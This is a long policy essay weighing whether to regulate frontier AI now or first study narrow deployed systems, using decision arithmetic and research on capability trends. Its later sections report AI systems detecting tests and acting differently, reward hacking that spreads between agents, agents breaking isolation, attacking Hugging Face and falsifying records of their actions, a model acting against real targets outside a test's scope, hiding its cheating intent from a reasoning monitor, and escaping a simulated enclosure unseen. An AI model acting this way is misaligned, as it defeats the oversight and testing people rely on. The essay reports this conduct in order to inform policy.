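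Progress may be slower where answers are hard to check. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatic checks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. But within a year, models had improved on such tasks from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones.

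*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), tries to measure the gap between tests and real work by comparing an extrapolation of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolation gives a length of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies company estimates of about twelve and nine minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the gap shrinks to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, another leading developer, because it has not published comparable data.

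The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same 10 per cent applies to the 3.6-month figure, horizons would grow by a factor of between 67 and 170 over two years.

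However, doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so models needed little added ability to advance from one to the other. Today's best models are well past that range.

A hundredfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete does not make it a hundred times more likely to hurt anyone, or make a two-year-old study worthless. If the sixty staff measured how often one chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, the figure would be out of date once the company replaced the model, but the list of hazards and the counting method would stay useful for longer. Findings about narrow systems may last longer still, because hospitals change their software slowly, as they did with Epic's sepsis alarm. Rapid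 progress in the strongest models therefore does little to weaken the case for studying that alarm to protect patients, though it does weaken the case for making stronger models wait until the study is finished.

### The case for acting on incomplete evidence

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal *Science*. They wanted governments to prepare for the largest risks well before they materialised. They wrote that climate change had taken decades to confront, and that decades could be too long for AI. Among other measures, they proposed policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches a set level of ability. Legislators could then agree on a response without agreeing on when they would need it.

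The "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from the same difference in speed. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes the dilemma worse because testers may miss a dangerous ability before release. A government that waits for more tests may therefore learn less than it expects. Bengio and colleagues do not say whether acting on weak evidence is worse than waiting for more, and they make no policy recommendations. The report's writing group included Kapoor and Kasirzadeh, who both want AI policymakers to learn from ordinary technologies.

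In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, known for the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes six theses it finds in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. The last two are about timing.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers can put "speculative" risks in a separate category and give them low priority. They contrast such risks, like that from the asteroid YR4, with the risk of nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replies that the contrast does not hold, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 per cent. New facts, such as a government's secret plans, could settle that question as well. The group accepts that AI is the harder case but considers the difference one of degree.

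The group then turns to COVID-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, while the other thought the worst outcomes were unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. Anyone who waited for proof that the virus would spread everywhere acted too late. The group concedes that some scares come to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. It asks only that people use their best judgement and not treat deep uncertainty as safety.

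The March 2020 example is good evidence for acting on a trend, but that trend was in illness and deaths that were already happening, while the trend in AI is in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the step from greater ability to catastrophe. They also do not recommend ignoring speculative risks, so the reply argues against a stronger position than theirs.

The last thesis is that nobody needs to prepare for what comes after the next stage of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for that stage. The AI Futures Project guesses that they mean 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electricity. It argues that some preparation would be worthwhile even then, and cites climate change, public debt, antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing as problems that earlier generations could have reduced. This is the more durable of the two arguments because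 it does not depend on AI advancing quickly, but it supports modest precautions more than strict limits.

The group itself expects rapid change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It puts the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. The group calls for developers to pause work on the strongest models, or at least slow it greatly. On its forecast, a two-year study that began in December 2026 would probably end at least a year after AI had taken over AI research.

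These forecasts have weaknesses. Their main source is an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of such an acceleration below 4 per cent.

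Their record is also mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that it was unclear what time horizon, if any, would mean AI could replace human programmers.

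On this evidence, a government should not treat 2027 as a deadline. But even a tenth of the group's lower estimate is a 3.5 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2028, and a plan that would fail if that happened needs a good reason.

### Weighing the two choices

Suppose a government can make a rule for stronger models now, or study the problem first and make the rule later. Let p be the chance that a rule made now fits the problem, and q the chance that a later rule does. V is the value of a fitting rule, and h is the harm that the government can expect meanwhile because it waited. Acting now is worth pV. Waiting is worth qV − h. So waiting is better only if

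(q − p)V > h

The left side is what the study gains, and the right side is what the delay costs.

Rules can also do harm. If a rule that does not fit costs C, for example by keeping useful medical software away from patients, and nobody can repeal it, the same reasoning gives

(q − p)(V + C) > h

All the numbers in this example are invented. A suitable rule would save 1,000 lives. The chance of choosing one is 0.4 now and 0.7 after a two-year study. Each year of delay leads to 100 deaths, and a bad rule does no harm. The study then saves 0.3 × 1,000, or 300, lives on average, and the delay leads to 200 deaths, so the government should wait. The other rows of the table change these assumptions.

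| Assumptions | Gain from waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 300 | 200 | Wait |
| Harm triples in the second year | 300 | 400 | Act now |
| Models change during the study, so q is only 0.5 | 100 | 200 | Act now |
| Harm triples, but a bad rule would cost 500 lives | 450 | 400 | Wait |

Rapid progress can affect both sides of the inequality. It can raise h, since stronger models may do more harm while the government waits. It can also lower q, because the study describes models that companies have since replaced. If q falls as low as p, the study does not improve the rule, and even a small h makes acting now the better choice. For a study of narrow systems, q also depends on how well the findings transfer to general-purpose models.

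Irreversible harm changes the calculation more than anything else. The first row could also include a disaster that would kill a million people and that an early rule would prevent. Waiting was ahead by 100 lives, so the early rule becomes the better choice if the chance of the disaster during the two years exceeds 100 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. No record of past events can show whether the chance is above or below that figure, so Narayanan and Kapoor would not let such an estimate decide policy. Yet a government that waits is still betting that the chance is low enough. The arithmetic can also be abused, since a large enough imagined disaster seems to justify any rule. The defence is to ask whether the proposed rule would really prevent the disaster.

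The formula assumes that the government chooses only once. If it can easily replace a bad rule, it can act now, continue the study and adopt the better rule when the results arrive. Giving the law an expiry date helps. A government therefore has the most reason to wait when rules are hard to repeal, and the most reason to act when harm is hard to undo.

### Slow adoption, bad rules and short delays

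One reply to the timing objection is that AI abilities do harm only when people use them, and adoption is slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor report on about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating someone's risk of committing another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. If hospitals and courts take that long to adopt new methods, h stays low for years, whatever models can do in a laboratory.

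The AI Futures Project answers that these are the most cautious users, and that the boldest users will determine the pace. A hospital has to buy a sepsis alarm, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The adopters that matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the AI companies already use their newest models in their own research.

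Kapoor and Narayanan have since limited the argument about slow adoption to jobs, in a May 2026 essay published with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but not of the dangers. They explain that the danger of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. Slow adoption may therefore give a government time to deal with unemployment, but not with cyberattacks. It also gives little protection against loss of control that begins inside an AI company.

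Their second reply concerns the damage bad rules can do. They are wary of "extraordinary interventions", which tend to restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies that are not directly responsible for it, and bypass normal lawmaking. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later governments undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet.

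Both examples show that C can be large. They also show that a bad rule need not be permanent, since the government eventually lifted the encryption controls and Congress narrowed the bill before passing it. Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that restriction always fails. They write that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons were very expensive, but that governments could enforce them to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

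Kapoor and Narayanan's third reply rests on AI having no equivalent of uranium. Other developers, especially those with government backing, can match the leading models within months, and models that anyone can download are also only months behind. Limiting the release of dangerous models would therefore delay access to such models by a few months at most. For a longer delay, the state would need to license models and control what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on resilience instead. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their computer systems, to pay outsiders who report them, and to screen orders for synthetic biological material.

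This is a serious objection to restricting releases, because it means even a well-designed limit has a small V. But a few months matter more than they used to, now that abilities double in less than four months. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their argument is also weaker against rules on what developers do before release, such as how closely they supervise AI agents that run experiments. Those rules protect people from accidents inside the company and remain useful when a competitor catches up, especially if the competitor has to follow them too.

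The essay does not support waiting, either. It calls resilience an urgent priority. A hospital can repair its network before it finishes studying its sepsis alarm. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the AI Futures Project about which early action to take, but they also complain that the federal government has done little even where the two camps agree, as on transparency and auditing.

### Rules that produce evidence

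The decision model treats all rules alike, but some need much less knowledge than others. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answer the evidence dilemma by distinguishing process rules from substantive rules. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance of the risks can be a reason to postpone substantive rules on AI, but argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because these are a way to end the ignorance.

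In the model, a duty to report incidents has a high p because it is useful whichever risks turn out to be real. Its C is usually low, and it raises q for any substantive rule that comes later, so there is little to gain by waiting.

Casper and colleagues propose fifteen measures. Developers would have to register their strongest models with the government, assess the risks and have outsiders assess them too, monitor how people use the models, and document how to shut them down. Other measures would protect whistleblowers and require prompt incident reports. By their count, the European Union had adopted nine of the fifteen in full by February 2025, while the United States had adopted one, a national AI institute.

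They do not think independent research can fill the gap by itself, because the evidence that reaches the public is biased in several ways. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A developer can train a language model to avoid openly prejudiced statements while subtler prejudice remains in how it describes people.

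A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine launches before the disaster of 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. The calculation for unbroken runs of success shows that nine launches cannot rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate as high as 28 per cent. The record of AI systems in use may be falsely reassuring in the same way.

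Companies also have a reason not to look for dangers. If an engineer describes a fault in an email, lawyers can use the email against the company in court, and legal guides warn businesses about this. If companies had a duty to keep records, they could no longer choose to leave faults undocumented. Courts could then compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors, which would reward the more careful companies.

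Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that their measures are a burden by saying that large developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding ones. They also answer the fear that process rules lead to stricter ones, saying this would happen only if the new information persuaded legislators. The first answer is weaker because they call the cost of requiring a company to register by mistake "practically negligible" without estimating it, and outside risk assessments are likely to cost far more than registration.

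A process rule also has to require the right information, and the American crash-reporting order does not, because it leaves out mileage. Someone also has to read the submissions, and the sixty staff could easily receive more risk assessments than they could check.

The larger limit is that process rules do not stop anyone from building or releasing a dangerous model. They work best for harms that give some warning, such as a growing number of break-ins by AI agents. An incident report comes too late to prevent a sudden and irreversible disaster. Still, the argument considerably weakens the prerequisite claim, which holds at most for substantive rules. Even for those rules, records of the strongest models are a more direct source of knowledge than records of sepsis alarms.

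### The demand for evidence as a way to stop regulation

Casper and colleagues distrust calls to gather evidence first partly because industries have used such calls to delay regulation. Tobacco companies, and later industries that contributed to acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and climate change, funded research that cast doubt on the harm, and then argued that the science was too uncertain to act on.

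California's AI safety bill of 2024, SB 1047, faced the same demand. Much of the bill consisted of process rules, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and report incidents. Zoe Lofgren and other Californian members of Congress wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach that followed empirical evidence and science. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, which is close to the deployed-first view. A few months later Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of other computer systems.

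The veto stopped the bill's reporting rules along with its limits on releasing models. A lack of evidence was used to argue against the bill, but the reporting rules would have helped collect that evidence.

To show the resemblance, Casper and colleagues print a passage from the Lofgren letter next to a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages do sound alike, but that does not make the letter wrong, because the evidence is sometimes weak. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one camp. They point out that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024, did not disclose the business ties of five of its seventeen authors. That is a reason to read the article more carefully, though its arguments could still be sound.

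A better test of someone who demands evidence is whether they support rules that would produce it. Narayanan, Kapoor and Kasirzadeh pass this test because all three want failures or near misses reported, while an opponent of SB 1047 who also rejected all incident reporting would not.

People who want to start with deployed systems should be wary of the demand for evidence, because opponents also use it against rules on those systems. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, said of AI discrimination that there "hasn't been massive evidence" of it, and called efforts to deal with it a solution in search of a problem. By that standard, the Dutch and Australian courts acted too early, because nobody had yet counted the victims.

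## The objection that narrow systems teach the wrong lessons

A study of narrow systems could finish in time and still be of little use for governing stronger AI. After two years of work on sepsis alarms and driver assistance, a regulator might know little about a model that writes software, and might feel more confident about it than it should. This objection combines three claims:

- *New hazards:* stronger AI can do harm in ways that narrow systems cannot.
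- *False assurance:* remedies that work on narrow systems may fail on stronger ones while people go on trusting them.
- *No fixed operating domain:* people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so the usual measurements of risk lose their meaning.

New hazards would be a reason to study stronger models too, but they would not make the work on alarms harmful. That work would be harmful if it created false assurance, because a government relying on a remedy that has stopped working may be worse off than one that knows it has no remedy.

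### Hazards in an imagined combat aircraft

More capable technology has brought unfamiliar failures before. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe one that engineers met in adaptive controllers in the 1970s and 1980s. A thermostat follows a fixed rule, but an adaptive controller also keeps re-estimating how the machine it controls behaves. While the machine runs steadily, the readings vary too little to support good estimates, so the estimates drift. After a long quiet period, the machine suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation makes the readings informative again, the estimates recover, and the machine settles. Experience with thermostats would not have prepared anyone for this "bursting", though engineers found ways to reduce it once they had seen it.

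AGI does not exist yet and cannot be observed, so Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft system run by AGI. They looked for its hazards using two methods from human factors, the study of how people and machines work together.

Work Domain Analysis describes a system in levels, from its purposes and values at the top to its physical equipment at the bottom. In the "Broken Nodes" version, analysts suppose that one entry fails and ask what harm could follow. If the entry were the value of avoiding civilian deaths, they would consider what the aircraft might do to complete its mission. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork maps the tasks, the people and machines that do them, and the information that passes between them. In its "Broken Links" version, analysts cut a connection, such as the one carrying an order to call off an attack,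 and work through the consequences.

Salmon and colleagues sorted the resulting risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement, in which people lose abilities because they depend on the system. They concluded that conventional safety management had never dealt with goal alignment or superintelligence risks. Existing design processes in defence could handle most of the performance risks, but the other categories needed new controls on developers, inside the AGI and in the organisations around it. Their earlier study, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), used only the Broken Nodes method. It found that the most critical risks came from an AGI that pursued its goals at the expense of other values or became too intelligent for people to manage, not from poor performance.

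The study is weak evidence that such hazards will occur. Analysts who imagine a machine far more intelligent than its operators are bound to find risks from the operators being unable to manage it, and a list of categories does not give their probabilities. The study also counts partly against the objection, because the analysts found the two unfamiliar categories with methods developed for ordinary systems, even though the existing controls did not carry over.

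*Forecasting Emergent Risks in Advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2022) applied the Broken Links method to an imaginary AGI that managed road traffic. Combat aircraft with some autonomy already exist, though they fall well short of AGI. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, an American Air Force unit is beginning to hand them over to operators, who have no guidance for judging whether an aircraft that surprises them is "smart or broken".

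### Models that recognise tests

Testers can assume that a sepsis alarm will not detect that it is being tested, but they can no longer safely assume this about the strongest general-purpose models.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

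*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models can tell tests from real use. It gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUC, the measure that researchers also used for sepsis alarms, ranged from 76 to 89 per cent (guessing would give 50), and the newest closed model from each company did better than its predecessors. Some of this may reflect style, since about 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts depended on which model had written them.

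This matters for safety if models behave differently when they suspect a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and fell when they introduced reasoning about a test. This is direct evidence that such reasoning changes behaviour, at least in the models involved.

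Other results vary. *SayDo* (2026) tested general-purpose models as controllers of simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the runs in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39 per cent of its other runs. Two other open models showed a gap in the same direction, but the study did not find that suspicion systematically changed outcomes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a quick experiment with Claude Fable 5.2. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the model's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). The author calls the work very tentative, and it used a single test environment.

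A narrow system can also behave differently under test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and limited pollution only during the test. But Volkswagen had installed the software deliberately, and investigators could look for the code and the people who had approved it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's guidance for Claude, by contrast, encourages the same behaviour whether or not anyone is testing. Yet in 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a review of the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. For three earlier models the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

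### Agents that act together

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to study whether they learn to cheat from one another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

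Catching cheating gave limited protection against more of it. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheating, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked better, with cheating at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them.

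Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results do not show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work. Cheating also does not seem to be an inevitable result of greater ability. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Another study that Vaid cites found the reverse order, with an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

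The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved similar behaviour on a larger scale and without a planted cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR judges that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers. They joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it lay outside their task. Agents also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

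OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR's investigators had good access but worked under constraints. They spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts, and let OpenAI remove confidential details. They state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where noted.

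Another incident that month is harder to attribute to confusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into someone else's software. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were not real. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

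When a sepsis alarm misses a patient, the cause is usually poor data or a poor model of the illness, and better information can help. Mythos 5, by contrast, could give the right answer and still do the wrong thing. This is close to what Salmon and colleagues called a goal alignment risk, though their example was an imaginary aircraft and Mythos 5 is a real system.

Some of these hazards have modest precedents. Williams and Yampolskiy mention bots that kept making competing edits to Wikipedia because their creators wanted different things. Those bots were following their instructions, but the agents in Vaid's experiments broke theirs after seeing what other agents had done. The claim about new hazards is therefore well supported for systems like alarms and welfare scoring. An inspector who knew only those systems would have no reason to check whether a system was reacting to being tested,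 or whether separate copies of it were communicating.

### Remedies that stop working

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) expect solutions to safety problems in present-day systems, such as self-driving cars, to help with more powerful AI if the solutions generalise. They warn that techniques that work now but fail to generalise "could yield a false sense of security". This is a reason to find out which techniques will last, which they call an important source of research problems, but not a reason to stop working on present systems. Their 29 research directions include explaining a system's decisions, making it report its confidence accurately and shutting it down safely, all of which a hospital would also want.

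The history of adversarial examples shows both outcomes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a system fail. Changing a single pixel can be enough to make an image classifier give the wrong label. Training on images with random noise does not remove the problem, because the worst alterations are so rare that chance seldom produces them. Researchers therefore trained classifiers on the worst alterations they could find within a limit. They wanted the label f(x) of an image x to stay the same under any small change δ:

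f(x + δ) = f(x) whenever no pixel changes by more than ε

A typical ε is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 256. This robust training helps, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that classifiers rely partly on patterns that people cannot see but that do help predict the label. Robust training removes those patterns along with the weakness they cause.

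The concept of adversarial examples also applies to general-purpose models, whose users search for inputs that make them misbehave. The guarantee available for some image classifiers, that no change smaller than a set size ε will alter the output, does not carry over. It depends on a measure of size under which small changes never alter the right answer. Small changes in brightness don't alter what a picture shows, but "5 mg" and "50 mg" differ by only one character in a prompt. Someone attacking a chatbot can also write any text at all, rather than make a small change to an innocent prompt. Developers can train a language model on known attacks, but this gives no assurance about the next one. A regulator who had learned to ask for a classifier's ε would be asking a chatbot's developer for a number that has no clear meaning.

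Reward misspecification has a similar history. It occurs when the score a system learns to maximise differs from what its designers want. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was trained on a boat-racing game and learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. Williams and Yampolskiy treat this as the same problem as adversarial examples, because the classifier and the game-playing program both do what their data or score specified rather than what people meant.

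The idea applies almost unchanged to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Forlini describes their behaviour as an extended form of reward hacking, the usual term for exploiting a flawed score. Game designers can correct the score or penalise the unwanted behaviour, but these remedies have transferred less well to such agents. Forlini reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but that some can still slip through, especially as its training tasks become more complex and its models more capable.

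Penalties can even make matters worse. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor that read a model's written reasoning to detect cheating. When they included the monitor's output in the training score and trained the model heavily on it, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. Anyone looking only at the monitor's results would have thought the problem was disappearing, which is the false sense of security that Critch and Krueger had in mind. This could not have happened with the boat, which produced no written reasoning.

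Some old remedies did carry over. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and AISI both strengthened the isolation of their test environments and their monitoring of agents. Those measures come from ordinary computer security, which predates both kinds of AI. They are useful but incomplete. 凤凰网科技 reports that when AISI tested a monitor that checked only a model's actions, Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated enclosure without triggering an alert in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model was an early version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64 per cent of all its runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

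Research on alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, shows that transfer can be uneven even within one model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour almost to zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on cases resembling the test also improved the model's test score, but not its results in separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts.

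These findings support the worry about false assurance, since a model can pass a test that resembles its training and fail elsewhere. They also suggest that teaching reasons may transfer better than correcting particular mistakes. But neither finding concerns a narrow system. None of this research measures how well a remedy that worked on a deployed alarm or car works on a current general-purpose model, which is the evidence a defender of the prerequisite claim most needs. The evidence on that kind of transfer consists mainly of histories like those of the classifier and the boat, in which the explanation of the problem remained useful for longer than the fix did.

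### Measurement without a fixed operating domain

For a sepsis alarm, the operating domain determines what to count, such as missed cases on a certain kind of ward. With a general-purpose model, the users choose the tasks, and the mix of tasks changes. If the model fails in a share r₁ of one kind of use, r₂ of another and so on, and these uses make up shares w₁, w₂ and so on of the total, its overall failure rate is

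R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of the letters it drafts and 20 per cent of its answers about drug doses. If 95 per cent of requests are for letters and 5 per cent about doses, R is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or 1.95 per cent. If the chatbot becomes popular with doctors and questions about doses rise to 30 per cent of requests, R becomes 6.7 per cent, although the software has not changed. The sum also leaves out the untested uses that people keep finding.

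One solution is to restrict the chatbot to a fixed domain. A hospital could allow it to answer only questions about doses of certain drugs on certain wards, measure its mistakes there and write a safety case for that use. This largely answers the objection for the hospital, but it does not help a national regulator that has to judge the model before buyers have decided how to use it.

Fixing the domain also works less well for agents, because unlike a sepsis alarm, they can leave it by their own actions. OpenAI's agents had a clearly stated domain, an isolated test environment, and got out of it. Sometimes the people in charge are mistaken about the domain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation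 with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Test awareness creates a separate difficulty. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, says safety benchmarks assume that behaviour under test conditions reliably indicates behaviour in use. Rates from peralice's experiment with Fable 5.2 illustrate what can happen when that assumption fails. Suppose a model cheats in 7 per cent of runs when it takes the situation for a test and in 34 per cent otherwise. If it took 90 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real jobs for tests, it would cheat in about 10 per cent of tests and 31 per cent of real jobs.

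| | Share taken for a test | Calculation | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| In tests | 90% | 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 34 | 9.7% |
| In real use | 10% | 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 34 | 31.3% |

Running more tests of the same kind would make the 9.7 per cent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 31.3 per cent. The rule for unbroken runs of success has the same weakness, since a long run in tests is weak evidence of success in real use if the model can distinguish the two.

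Epic's tests of its sepsis alarm were misleading too, and outside researchers corrected them with data from real wards. The equivalent for a general-purpose model is to watch it in use or make the tests more realistic. More realistic tests reduce the problem but do not yet remove it. AISI simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company and found that models considered whether they were being tested much less often there than in a standard testing tool. In another AISI study, however, every model tested could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

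### Safety engineering for loss of control

Defenders of the deployed-first view can reply that safety engineering has always advanced incrementally. Kasirzadeh relies on this history to argue that AI should learn from aviation. The history of adaptive controllers partly supports this reply, because engineers encountered an unfamiliar failure and found ways to reduce it. But they had to study adaptive controllers to do so, and another decade of work on thermostats would not have revealed the problem. An incremental approach to AI would likewise mean examining each new kind of system as it appears, including the general-purpose models that already exist.

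The methods of safety engineering may stay useful longer than its specific fixes. Some work applies STPA to the strongest models, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STPA and the accident theory behind it to look for the causes of loss of control. Its scenarios range from an AI system that quickly copies itself out of its developer's reach to a gradual loss of human influence.

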